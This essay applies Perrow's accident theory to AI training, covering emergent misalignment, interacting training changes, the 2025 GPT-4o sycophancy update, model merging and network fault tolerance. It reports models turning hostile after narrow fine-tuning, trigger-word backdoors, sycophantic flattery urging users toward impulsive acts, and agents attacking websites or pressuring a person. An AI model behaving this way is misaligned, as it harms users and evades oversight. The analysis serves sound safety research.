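Schreiber and Goldstein tested how reliably the original result holds. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code and compared the two versions of each model on 240 unfinished sentences. The secure-code versions controlled for the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4o again became misaligned. The only open models to do so in both of their training runs were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights. Three others did so in one run. Across all 13 models, size explained 45 percent of the variation in the effect.

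All 12 models tested became misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice. This is partly because the test sentences also concerned safety and harm, which made them closer to the training data. Across both experiments, effects far from the training data, such as those of insecure code, are rare in smaller models, while effects close to it are common.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility to emergent misalignment spanned almost the full scale it used. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but the other six showed no consistent improvement with release date. All eight also became less coherent after fine-tuning, and two lost more than five percentage points of general capability, so part of what looks like misalignment may be general damage to the model.

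### Remedies

Several methods reduce the effect. The table gives results reported by Schreiber and Goldstein and by Wang and colleagues, some of them from earlier work. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the bad behavior to the training prompts, much as the users in the second control asked for insecure code.

| Remedy | Reported result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Prevented the effect in 5 of 7 affected code runs while keeping at least 90% of the trained skill | Could not do the same for medical advice |
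| Use a much lower learning rate | Removed 76.5% of the misalignment in GPT-4o and kept 97.7% of the skill | Some misalignment remained |
| Train on harmless examples afterwards | 200 examples fully suppressed the effect | May depend on the examples chosen |
| Inoculation prompting | Cut the rate from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini | Targeted prompts can bring the behavior back |
| Suppress unwanted concepts during fine-tuning | Reduced the effect about tenfold | Requires a sparse autoencoder and human work for each model |

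Researchers disagree about how well stopping fine-tuning early would prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned most of the coding skill before they became misaligned, and they attribute the misalignment to training for too long. Betley and colleagues followed Qwen2.5-Coder-32B through training and found that the skill kept improving while misalignment grew, so they doubted that stopping early would be a simple fix. The two studies used different models and measures, and Schreiber and Goldstein's own results differed considerably between models.

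Rao and colleagues cast doubt on how easily safe examples repair a misaligned model. They trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to restore good behavior, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

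A remedy can also hide misalignment without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three methods used in practice reduced the rate of misaligned answers, but some answers were still misaligned in particular contexts only, including harmless ones. Betley and colleagues showed earlier that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a trigger word. An engineer who tested either kind of model without the relevant context or trigger word would see nothing wrong.

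### Whether anyone expected it

When the result came out, Evans wrote that his team had surveyed researchers who did not know about it, and that those researchers had not expected it. The blog post *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes his statements, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reports that the experts found the effect highly unexpected. Intelligibberish describes a pre-registered survey that took place before the experiments, but according to Evans's own account, which is the better source, his team ran the survey after it had the result and before the result was public.

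Evans calls it "a little survey", so it deserves only modest weight. Its main advantage is that respondents answered without knowing the result, so they could not claim in hindsight to have expected it.

The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* states that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had predicted this kind of behavior. One of the journal's referees called the spread from insecure code to hostility toward humans "very surprising". The same referee mentioned a possible link to the Waluigi effect, an informal conjecture that training a model to play a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. This conjecture is the closest thing to a prediction in the review, but it doesn't specifically cover the effect of training on insecure code.

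Another referee argued that the result was unsurprising. Earlier research had found a single direction that controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, so narrow training could be expected to weaken refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that refusals concern harmful requests, whereas their model gave harmful answers to innocent ones. The jailbreak control supports this reply, because removing refusals did not produce the same misalignment. The referee also judged the result after learning it, a problem the survey avoided.

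### How well Perrow's concepts fit

The common-mode connection is the mark of Perrow's interactive complexity that best fits emergent misalignment, because a change to the toxic persona feature disturbs answers about code, money and marriage. The connection was also invisible in practice before 2025, since neither the training examples nor a test of coding skill would have revealed it.

Perrow defines a system accident as involving several failures, but a single flawed training set was enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. A component failure accident can have a single cause, but its consequences are expected, and this misalignment was not. Emergent misalignment therefore falls between Perrow's two types of accident. Whether the definition of a system accident should require several failures is a separate question.

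The shared direction might also mean the system is simpler than it first appeared. If one feature controls the misbehavior, engineers can watch that feature during training. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes signaled misalignment before it appeared in the sampled answers. An interaction that engineers can see and measure is closer to what Perrow called linear.

One feature does not account for everything. Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness occurred together in only 5 of 15 affected cases, so a monitor for one could miss the other. Rao and colleagues tracked another proposed warning sign, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes. It appeared only in the first round of training, although the model's behavior also changed in later rounds.

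Even so, researchers are getting better at predicting emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. An engineer could use a method like this to estimate, before training, how much misalignment a planned training set would cause.

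Knowing about the effect has not prevented surprises. In mid-2026, Evans told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had trained models for internal use to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could measure dangerous capabilities. This unintentionally made the models somewhat misaligned. Anthropic's staff had been using them without realizing this, more than a year after the first paper on emergent misalignment.

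## Harmless changes that combine badly

A single flawed training set is enough to cause emergent misalignment, but Perrow's definition of a system accident requires several failures. In *Accidents, Normal* he added that each failure may be "quite small". The closest counterpart in a network is a set of weight changes that each look harmless and cause harm only together.

### The interaction term

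Suppose F measures an unwanted behavior, such as how often a network with weights θ flatters its users. One engineer makes a change a to the weights, and another makes a change b. The interaction term is the part of their joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = F(θ + a + b) − F(θ + a) − F(θ + b) + F(θ)

If the two effects simply add up, the interaction is zero. For small changes, a Taylor expansion gives an estimate:

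F(θ + a) ≈ F(θ) + g · a + ½aᵀHa

Here g is the gradient of F, and H is a table of second derivatives, which give how much the slope for one weight changes when another weight moves. Expanding F(θ + b) and F(θ + a + b) in the same way and putting all three into the definition cancels everything except one term:

interaction ≈ aᵀHb

The first-order estimate −η(g_A · g_B) leaves out the interaction, which also grows faster than first-order effects. Doubling both changes doubles the first-order effects but quadruples the interaction.

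The simplest example is F = w₁ × w₂, with both weights starting at zero.

| Change | Weights | F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Raise the first weight | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Raise the second weight | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Raise both | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Neither change does harm alone, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and all of the harm comes from the combination. Both slopes are zero at the start, so measuring them would not reveal the danger. The two changes also affect different weights, so an engineer checking for overlap would find none. Such products are common in networks because a signal that passes through two layers is multiplied by a weight in each.

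An interaction can also reduce harm. In the example, raising one weight and lowering the other gives −1. *DisTaC* (2025) derives the same kind of cross-term for two sets of weight changes and notes that it can be positive or negative.

Whether two changes interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a model flatters users in 0.1 percent of its answers, and each of two changes multiplies the odds of flattery by ten. Either change alone raises the rate to about 1 percent, and both together raise it to about 9 percent. Measured in percentage points, the interaction is about 7, because the joint increase is that much larger than the sum of the separate increases. Measured in log-odds, the interaction is zero. Two changes can therefore have a surprisingly large joint effect even though each multiplies the odds by the same factor as it did alone.

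### Counting the tests

In the example, testing each change alone misses the harm because both tests give zero. Testing pairs would catch it, but n changes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ combinations in total.

| Tests for 20 changes | Number |
|---|---|
| Each change alone | 20 |
| Every pair | 190 |
| Every group of three | 1,140 |
| Every combination of two or more | 1,048,555 |

At one hour per test, testing every pair would take about eight days, and testing every combination would take about 120 years. Testing only pairs can also miss harmful combinations. If F = w₁ × w₂ × w₃, each change passes alone and in pairs, and only all three together cause harm.

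Small interactions can also add up. If each of the 20 changes adds 0.01 to F, together they add 0.2. If the interaction between each of the 190 pairs adds 0.01 as well, the interactions add another 1.9, even though testing any one pair would show an increase of only 0.03.

Real training can involve far more than 20 changes. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), summarizing a Fortune article, says that companies run tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises at once and rely on other AI models to monitor them. Ten thousand exercises would form nearly 50 million pairs.

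However, a developer releases only one combination, and one test of the finished model can reveal the harm if it measures the right behavior. Finding the cause takes longer. If one pair of changes is responsible, leaving out either change removes the harm, so 20 more tests, each omitting a different change, identify both. But if two separate pairs can each cause the full harm, omitting just one change never removes it.

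### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented candidate for such an accident is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention combined changes. The programmer Simon Willison called that account "relatively thin". OpenAI then published a second account, which Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

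The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company often tests many small training adjustments independently, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

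A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three new signals gives the flattering answer 0.4 points more. With one new signal, the frank answer still scores 0.6 higher, and with two it scores 0.2 higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, so training starts to favor flattery even though the signals' effects simply add together. OpenAI gave no such figures, so this example illustrates its explanation but doesn't confirm it.

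Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well. Their approval was a misleading gauge, like the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their approval can rise as a model becomes more sycophantic.

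OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when user tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates. These measures make OpenAI more likely to notice a bad combination, but the company did not announce any plan to test each change with and without the others.

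### What OpenAI's accounts leave open

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The known facts fit at least three explanations. The changes may have interacted, producing a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Each may have made the model slightly more sycophantic, until the total was large enough for users to notice. Or the thumbs-up reward alone may have caused most of the increase in sycophancy, which is closer to the company's first account.

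Choosing between these explanations would require sycophancy scores for models trained with only some of the changes, and OpenAI published none. Each change had "looked beneficial individually", but a change can improve the scores a company tracks and still make the model more sycophantic.

Perrow described the same gap in accident investigations. If investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame those conditions, but nobody studies the plants that had A and B and no accident. A developer can fill this gap more easily than a plant owner, because it can train another copy of the model without one of the changes, while nobody can rebuild a reactor to see whether it would melt down again. Training another copy is expensive for a large model.

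Some of the interaction may also have taken place outside the weights. OpenAI had seen user memory, the stored details about a person that ChatGPT supplies to the model, worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so only the route to this kind of harm was unfamiliar. The update broadly resembles a system accident, but the unexpected interaction, the most important element of such an accident, remains unproven.

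### Later reports from developers

As of late October 2026, no developer seems to have published a second case in which individually acceptable training changes interacted to cause harm. In the nearest reported case, from April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests but hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. The case has the structure of Perrow's accident, but it provides little evidence about interactions among the weights because they did not change.

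The same report shows how hard such problems are to trace. Two other faults, a lower default setting for reasoning effort and a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, affected different users at different times. Together they looked like one broad decline, which Anthropic could not at first reproduce in its own tests.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favored metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and reusing the model's own outputs as training examples probably reinforced it. Because the fault began with one misdirected reward, it is closer to emergent misalignment than to several harmless changes combining.

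The best-known AI incidents of 2026 were of another kind, including attacks on outside websites by AI agents and a model's use of fake identities to pressure a person (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). The lack of further cases of training changes interacting badly is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because a developer would have to retrain the model without each change to recognize one, and might not publish the result.

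### Adding weight changes together

Researchers who study model merging can make the comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. They fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks and subtract the original weights from each copy. The difference is a task vector. As *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) explains, they can then add several task vectors to the original weights:

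merged weights = θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each λ sets the strength of one task vector τ. Adding two task vectors, a and b, to the model at full strength gives the θ + a + b in the interaction term. Researchers can test a and b separately.

Adding task vectors often works. Merged versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, keep much of the accuracy of the separate models. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that the vectors barely interfere with one another in CLIP within a small region around the original weights. This fits the estimate aᵀHb, which shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller.

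Engineers can also use linearized fine-tuning to make the effects closer to additive. They train an approximation of the network whose outputs change in proportion to changes in its weights, so the outputs have no interaction term. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) found that this substantially reduced the number of inputs on which merging changed an image model's answer. A task vector can still disturb another task through its first-order effect, but *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that this disturbance also vanishes, in the linear approximation, if the tasks rely on separate features.

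Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) made the most direct measurement in language models in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*. They merged pairs of task vectors at 36 combinations of strength and compared each merged model's next-token prediction with the one expected if the effects added up. To compare pairs, they divided this difference, the interaction, by the merged model's total change from the original. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the ratio on programming prompts was about 0.4 percent when they merged a programming vector with a random one, 2.5 percent with a mathematics vector and 8.5 percent with a safety-training vector. Related changes therefore interacted more than arbitrary ones, which gives engineers some idea of which pairs to test first.

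Some interactions were also predictable. Before training the model on summarization and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted which pairs involving these new tasks would interact more. All eight of their main comparisons came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt. All eight also came out as predicted on instruction prompts alone, but only four did on programming prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

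The interaction also depended heavily on the wording around a prompt. The table shows how much higher the ratio was for programming with safety than for programming with mathematics.

| Prompts | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, plain | 0.4 |
| Programming problems, plain | 6.9 |
| The same programming problems in the template used for fine-tuning | 0.3 |
| The same programming problems in an unfamiliar chat template | 12.5 |

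A developer who tested the merged model only in the familiar template would see almost no difference, but the template may not have removed the interaction. Zhu and colleagues cite a companion study in which such templates greatly increased the model's total change, so the interaction became a smaller share of it.

The ratio measures any departure from simple addition, so a high ratio does not necessarily mean harm. Zhu and colleagues found no clear difference between the two pairs when they had the merged models write working programs. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) argues that damage from merging depends on the direction of the interaction inside the network, not its size.

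Losses are clearer when researchers merge many models at once. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, formed 25 random groups of eight fine-tuned models. In two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30 percent of its performance after merging, and only one group stayed within 10 percent of the original models. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging eight task vectors hurt some tasks much more than others. Accuracy at recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing fell from 88.0 to 63.2 percent, while accuracy at judging whether a text is positive or negative fell only from 96.0 to 94.5 percent.

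Averaging eight task vectors applies each at one-eighth of its strength, so some of this loss may come from weakened skills rather than from interaction. But Cao and colleagues found that the choice of tasks mattered much more than the merging method. Differences between the models' internal activations predicted the losses well, while simple comparisons of the weight changes, such as how often they had opposite signs, barely predicted them. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) similarly found that comparing gradients was more useful than comparing the distances and angles between task vectors. An engineer who looks only at the weight changes may therefore miss a bad combination, as in the example with w₁ and w₂.

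There is less evidence that ordinary merging makes safe models dangerous. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways the original models did not. But *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairs of five task-specific models, for two sizes of Llama 2, and the merged models complied with none of the harmful requests. The requests were openly harmful, and models have usually learned to refuse those, so the test could have missed subtler problems.

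Some reported losses of safety have simpler causes than interaction. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites work by Hammoud and colleagues for cases where safe models merged into a misaligned one, but the main conclusion it draws from that work is that one misaligned model can spoil a merge, which is closer to a single faulty component. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that mixing a tuned model with its original version lowered its scores for avoiding toxic text, which may only reflect weaker safety training. The clearest case of safe parts forming an unsafe whole is a deliberate one. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes models that attackers can build to pass safety checks separately but become unsafe once merged. How often developers would create such a combination by accident is unknown.

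## Slack and redundancy while the model runs

A model's weights change during training and merging but stay fixed while it runs. During a run, tight coupling concerns whether an error partway through a calculation spreads to the output or dies out first.

### Perrow's marks in a forward pass

Perrow never applied his marks of tight coupling to a forward pass, but most of them are easy to check:

- **Delay.** A pass through a large model usually takes a fraction of a second, too little time for anyone to examine it. But a pause would do no harm. An engineer can stop the calculation between two layers and resume it the next day with the same result, whereas a steam generator would have boiled dry.
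- **Sequence.** Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so the order is fixed.
- **Method.** The weights and the input determine one calculation, and the network has no other way to reach an answer.
- **Intervention.** Nobody normally steps in partway. Gurnee and colleagues did so when they replaced "France" with "China" in a model's activations, but only with software they had prepared beforehand.
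- **Slack and substitutes.** Engineers do not install spare layers or backup neurons.

Apart from the harmless pause, this looks like tight coupling. But training may produce slack that nobody designed, and one feature of language models makes this more likely. A layer does not replace the activations it receives. It adds its own contribution to them:

x_next = x + c

Here x is the list of activations that reaches the layer, and c is what the layer adds. Engineers call this a residual connection. If the layer added nothing, x would still reach the next layer.

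### Removing layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighboring ones in language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The altered models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of the original's prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the order of the layers matters less than it seems. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections let training form many short routes through the network. The contributions of these routes add up, so no single route is essential.

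Other experiments found larger differences between layers. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers from GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-8B, and *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed each of the 30 layers of a very small model in turn. Perplexity, which appears in the table, rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Removed | Result |
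|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Layer 5 | Kept 90.8% of its accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
| GPT-2 Medium | Layer 0 | Accuracy on the same test fell to zero |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 36 layers | Kept 80.7% of its average accuracy on four tests |
| SmolLM2-135M | Layer 17 | Perplexity fell by 0.6% |
| SmolLM2-135M | Layer 11 | Perplexity rose by about 63,000% |

Layer 11 lies well inside SmolLM2, so not every model can spare its middle layers.

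The amount of slack also depends on the task. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Summaries mostly stayed good, but removing certain layers sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B without some of its middle layers often got sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 wrong, although it had to produce only the first token of the answer. Its text remained largely fluent, so a reader might not have noticed the damage.

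Retraining did not fully repair larger losses. After Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers, the model solved 0.9 percent of school mathematics problems in a test set, down from 79.3 percent. Further training on similar problems raised the score to only 51.5 percent. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that removing two or three layers eliminated the gains that reasoning models normally get from reasoning for longer. However, models trained in step-by-step reasoning seem somewhat more robust than others to the loss of a single layer, according to *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025).

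The difference probably arises because a summary can lose a detail and still be fair, while one wrong digit early in a calculation makes everything after it wrong.

### Self-repair

When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes make up for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport a player plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different statement, so that it no longer carried the right information. Then they measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the original answer's score, which the model converts into a probability.

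When McGrath and colleagues damaged one layer, a later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than it had before. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the score. Most other attention layers hardly changed, although McGrath and colleagues note that one might expect failures to cascade. They call the layers "relatively loosely coupled", meaning that damage to one affects only a few later ones. Keeping failures local is one part of what Perrow means by loose coupling.

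Perrow held that a tightly coupled plant depends mostly on the substitutes its designers thought of, but nobody designed the substitute in this network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, doesn't explain it either, because the engineers didn't use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident and so favors networks that can do without them.

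Later work found that this repair is partial and erratic. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's contribution, so disabling the head improved the prediction.

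Part of the repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the scores, the model divides its activations by a number S that reflects their overall size. A head that supports the right answer usually points the same way as much of the rest, so disabling it lowers S to a smaller value S′. Dividing by a smaller number makes everything else larger:

change in score ≈ (S/S′ − 1) × old score − (S/S′) × head's contribution

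If the old score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

Self-repair can also hide a fault. An engineer who disables a head and sees little change may conclude that the head does nothing, when another part has compensated for its loss. If that other part also failed, the harm could be much greater than the engineer would expect from testing each one separately.

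Layers also counteract one another when nothing is wrong. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the activations. In five of seven families of open models, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This resembles a buffer, but the next layer canceled changes only in some directions and reinforced them in a smaller group of others. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, yet it tolerates the loss of most layers well, so the pattern cannot explain all of the slack.

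### Why width helps against random faults

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, worked out how much random damage should affect a network's output. They assumed that each neuron fails independently with a small probability p and then outputs zero. Their simplest example averages n neurons:

y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

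If every neuron normally has activation 1, the correct output is 1. Failures lower it by p on average, and the variance of the error is about p/n. At the opposite extreme, the output depends on a single neuron, y = x₁. The average error is still p, but the variance is about p, however many other neurons there are.

If each neuron fails with probability p = 0.001 and the averaging network has n = 1,000 neurons, it usually loses no more than two, so its output is at most 0.2 percent too low. The network that depends on one neuron gives exactly the right output 999 times in 1,000 and zero otherwise.

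For other networks, let sᵢ be the change in the output when neuron i fails. For rare failures,

average error ≈ p × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

variance ≈ p × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If the neurons share influence evenly, each sᵢ is proportional to 1/n and the variance shrinks as 1/n. Greater width therefore makes the error more predictable but does not reduce its average. Concentrated influence is dangerous because the shares are squared. If one neuron in 1,000 had half the total influence and the rest shared the other half, the variance would be about 250 times as large as with equal shares.

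This result applies only when failures are rare and independent, and when neighboring neurons do similar things. A common-mode fault violates independence, and neighboring neurons in real networks may not be so similar. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also proved that calculating the error for an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

### Single weights and flipped bits

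Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can destroy some language models' ability to write text. Perplexity rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy on test questions fell to the level of guessing.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models by zeroing the super weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Text prediction collapsed in all five. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-choice questions fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent, so a multiple-choice test alone would have badly understated the damage.

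Subramanian and colleagues found no measurable effect in five other models, but they chose the weights in those models by size alone and may have missed the ones that matter. Where super weights exist, engineers can look for them in advance. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes for all 1,000 text samples.

Hardware faults are a more direct test of random damage. A voltage fluctuation or a high-energy particle can flip a bit, one of the zeros and ones a processor uses to store numbers. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits while a graphics processor ran six language models with up to 3.2 billion weights. They counted a run as abnormal if the program crashed or even one token changed. The share of abnormal runs rose as they flipped more bits per run, up to eight.

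Such a rise does not by itself show that the faults interacted. If each fault independently spoiled 20 percent of runs, eight would spoil 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent. This measure also counts a changed comma the same as a ruined answer, so it cannot show whether several faults together make an error worse.

The effect of a fault also depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than one ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. According to *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), the error from a single flipped bit can spread through the calculation and change the model's prediction.

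### Robust yet fragile

A system can tolerate most damage and still have a few points where a small fault ruins it. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, call such systems "robust yet fragile". By their definition, a claim that a system is robust must name the property that should stay the same and the disturbances it should withstand. A model's text prediction can be robust to the loss of a random weight and fragile to the loss of a super weight. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random failure of one weight has a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting a given super weight, so random testing would almost never find it.

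Alderson and Doyle also argue that fragility often comes from the mechanisms that provide robustness. The Ariane 5 rocket had a backup flight computer, but on the first flight the same software error crashed the backup and, moments later, the main computer, and the rocket was destroyed.

Residual connections may have a similar drawback. They carry activations past a layer that adds nothing, but they also carry an extreme wrong value to every later layer. In self-repair, a head and its substitute may fail together if they read the same corrupted activations.

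### Errors over many steps

A model's answer takes many forward passes, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a wrong token can affect everything after it. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by ρ and adds a new random error of typical size 1.

| ρ | Effect on earlier errors | Typical error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Partly corrected | 2.3 |
| 1 | Left alone | 10 |
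| 1.1 | Amplified | About 30,000 |

The example shows how much depends on whether later steps correct earlier ones, although errors in text do not have a single size. Reasoning models sometimes correct themselves by going back over their work. A program can also stop between tokens, check the text, delete a faulty passage and run the model again. Generation therefore offers the pauses that a single forward pass lacks. These pauses help less when a model acts in the world, because deleting the text does not recall an email the model has sent.

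Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models make the same errors each time. They usually ran a model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

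error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an average squared error of 9. All of that error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is right, so its error-incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues liken the first kind of failure to consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and the second to an industrial accident.

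They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Inconsistency grew with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Among answers to the same question, the longer half had higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although it was about as accurate, so the growth was not only because hard questions take longer.

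Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of several sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

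Averaging several answers lowered the variance, which was proportional to 1/E for E answers, but did not change the bias. The averaging neurons of El-Mhamdi and colleagues follow the same rule. In both cases, redundancy reduces random error but not error that all the copies share.

A model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong, so the results do not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget on science questions, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. They did not test a mechanism, though they note that variance usually builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it. The larger models made fewer errors overall, so a larger share of error from variance need not mean more accidents.

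Their main tests had known right answers, and they saw no serious mismatch there between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They warn that bias could dominate where such a mismatch exists. The models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at correcting themselves.

The comparison with industrial accidents is looser than Perrow's theory, which requires failures to interact unexpectedly for something to count as a system accident. Variance measures only how much repeated runs differ. A single random slip can make errors inconsistent without any interaction, and an unexpected interaction can cause the same error every time.

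### More than one position on the scale

Speed and a fixed sequence matter in the plants Perrow studied because people need time to work around a failure. A neural network repairs itself within the forward pass, without an operator, so its speed and fixed sequence make it look more tightly coupled than it is. For ordinary text prediction with random damage to the middle layers, a running network is on the loosely coupled side of Perrow's scale.

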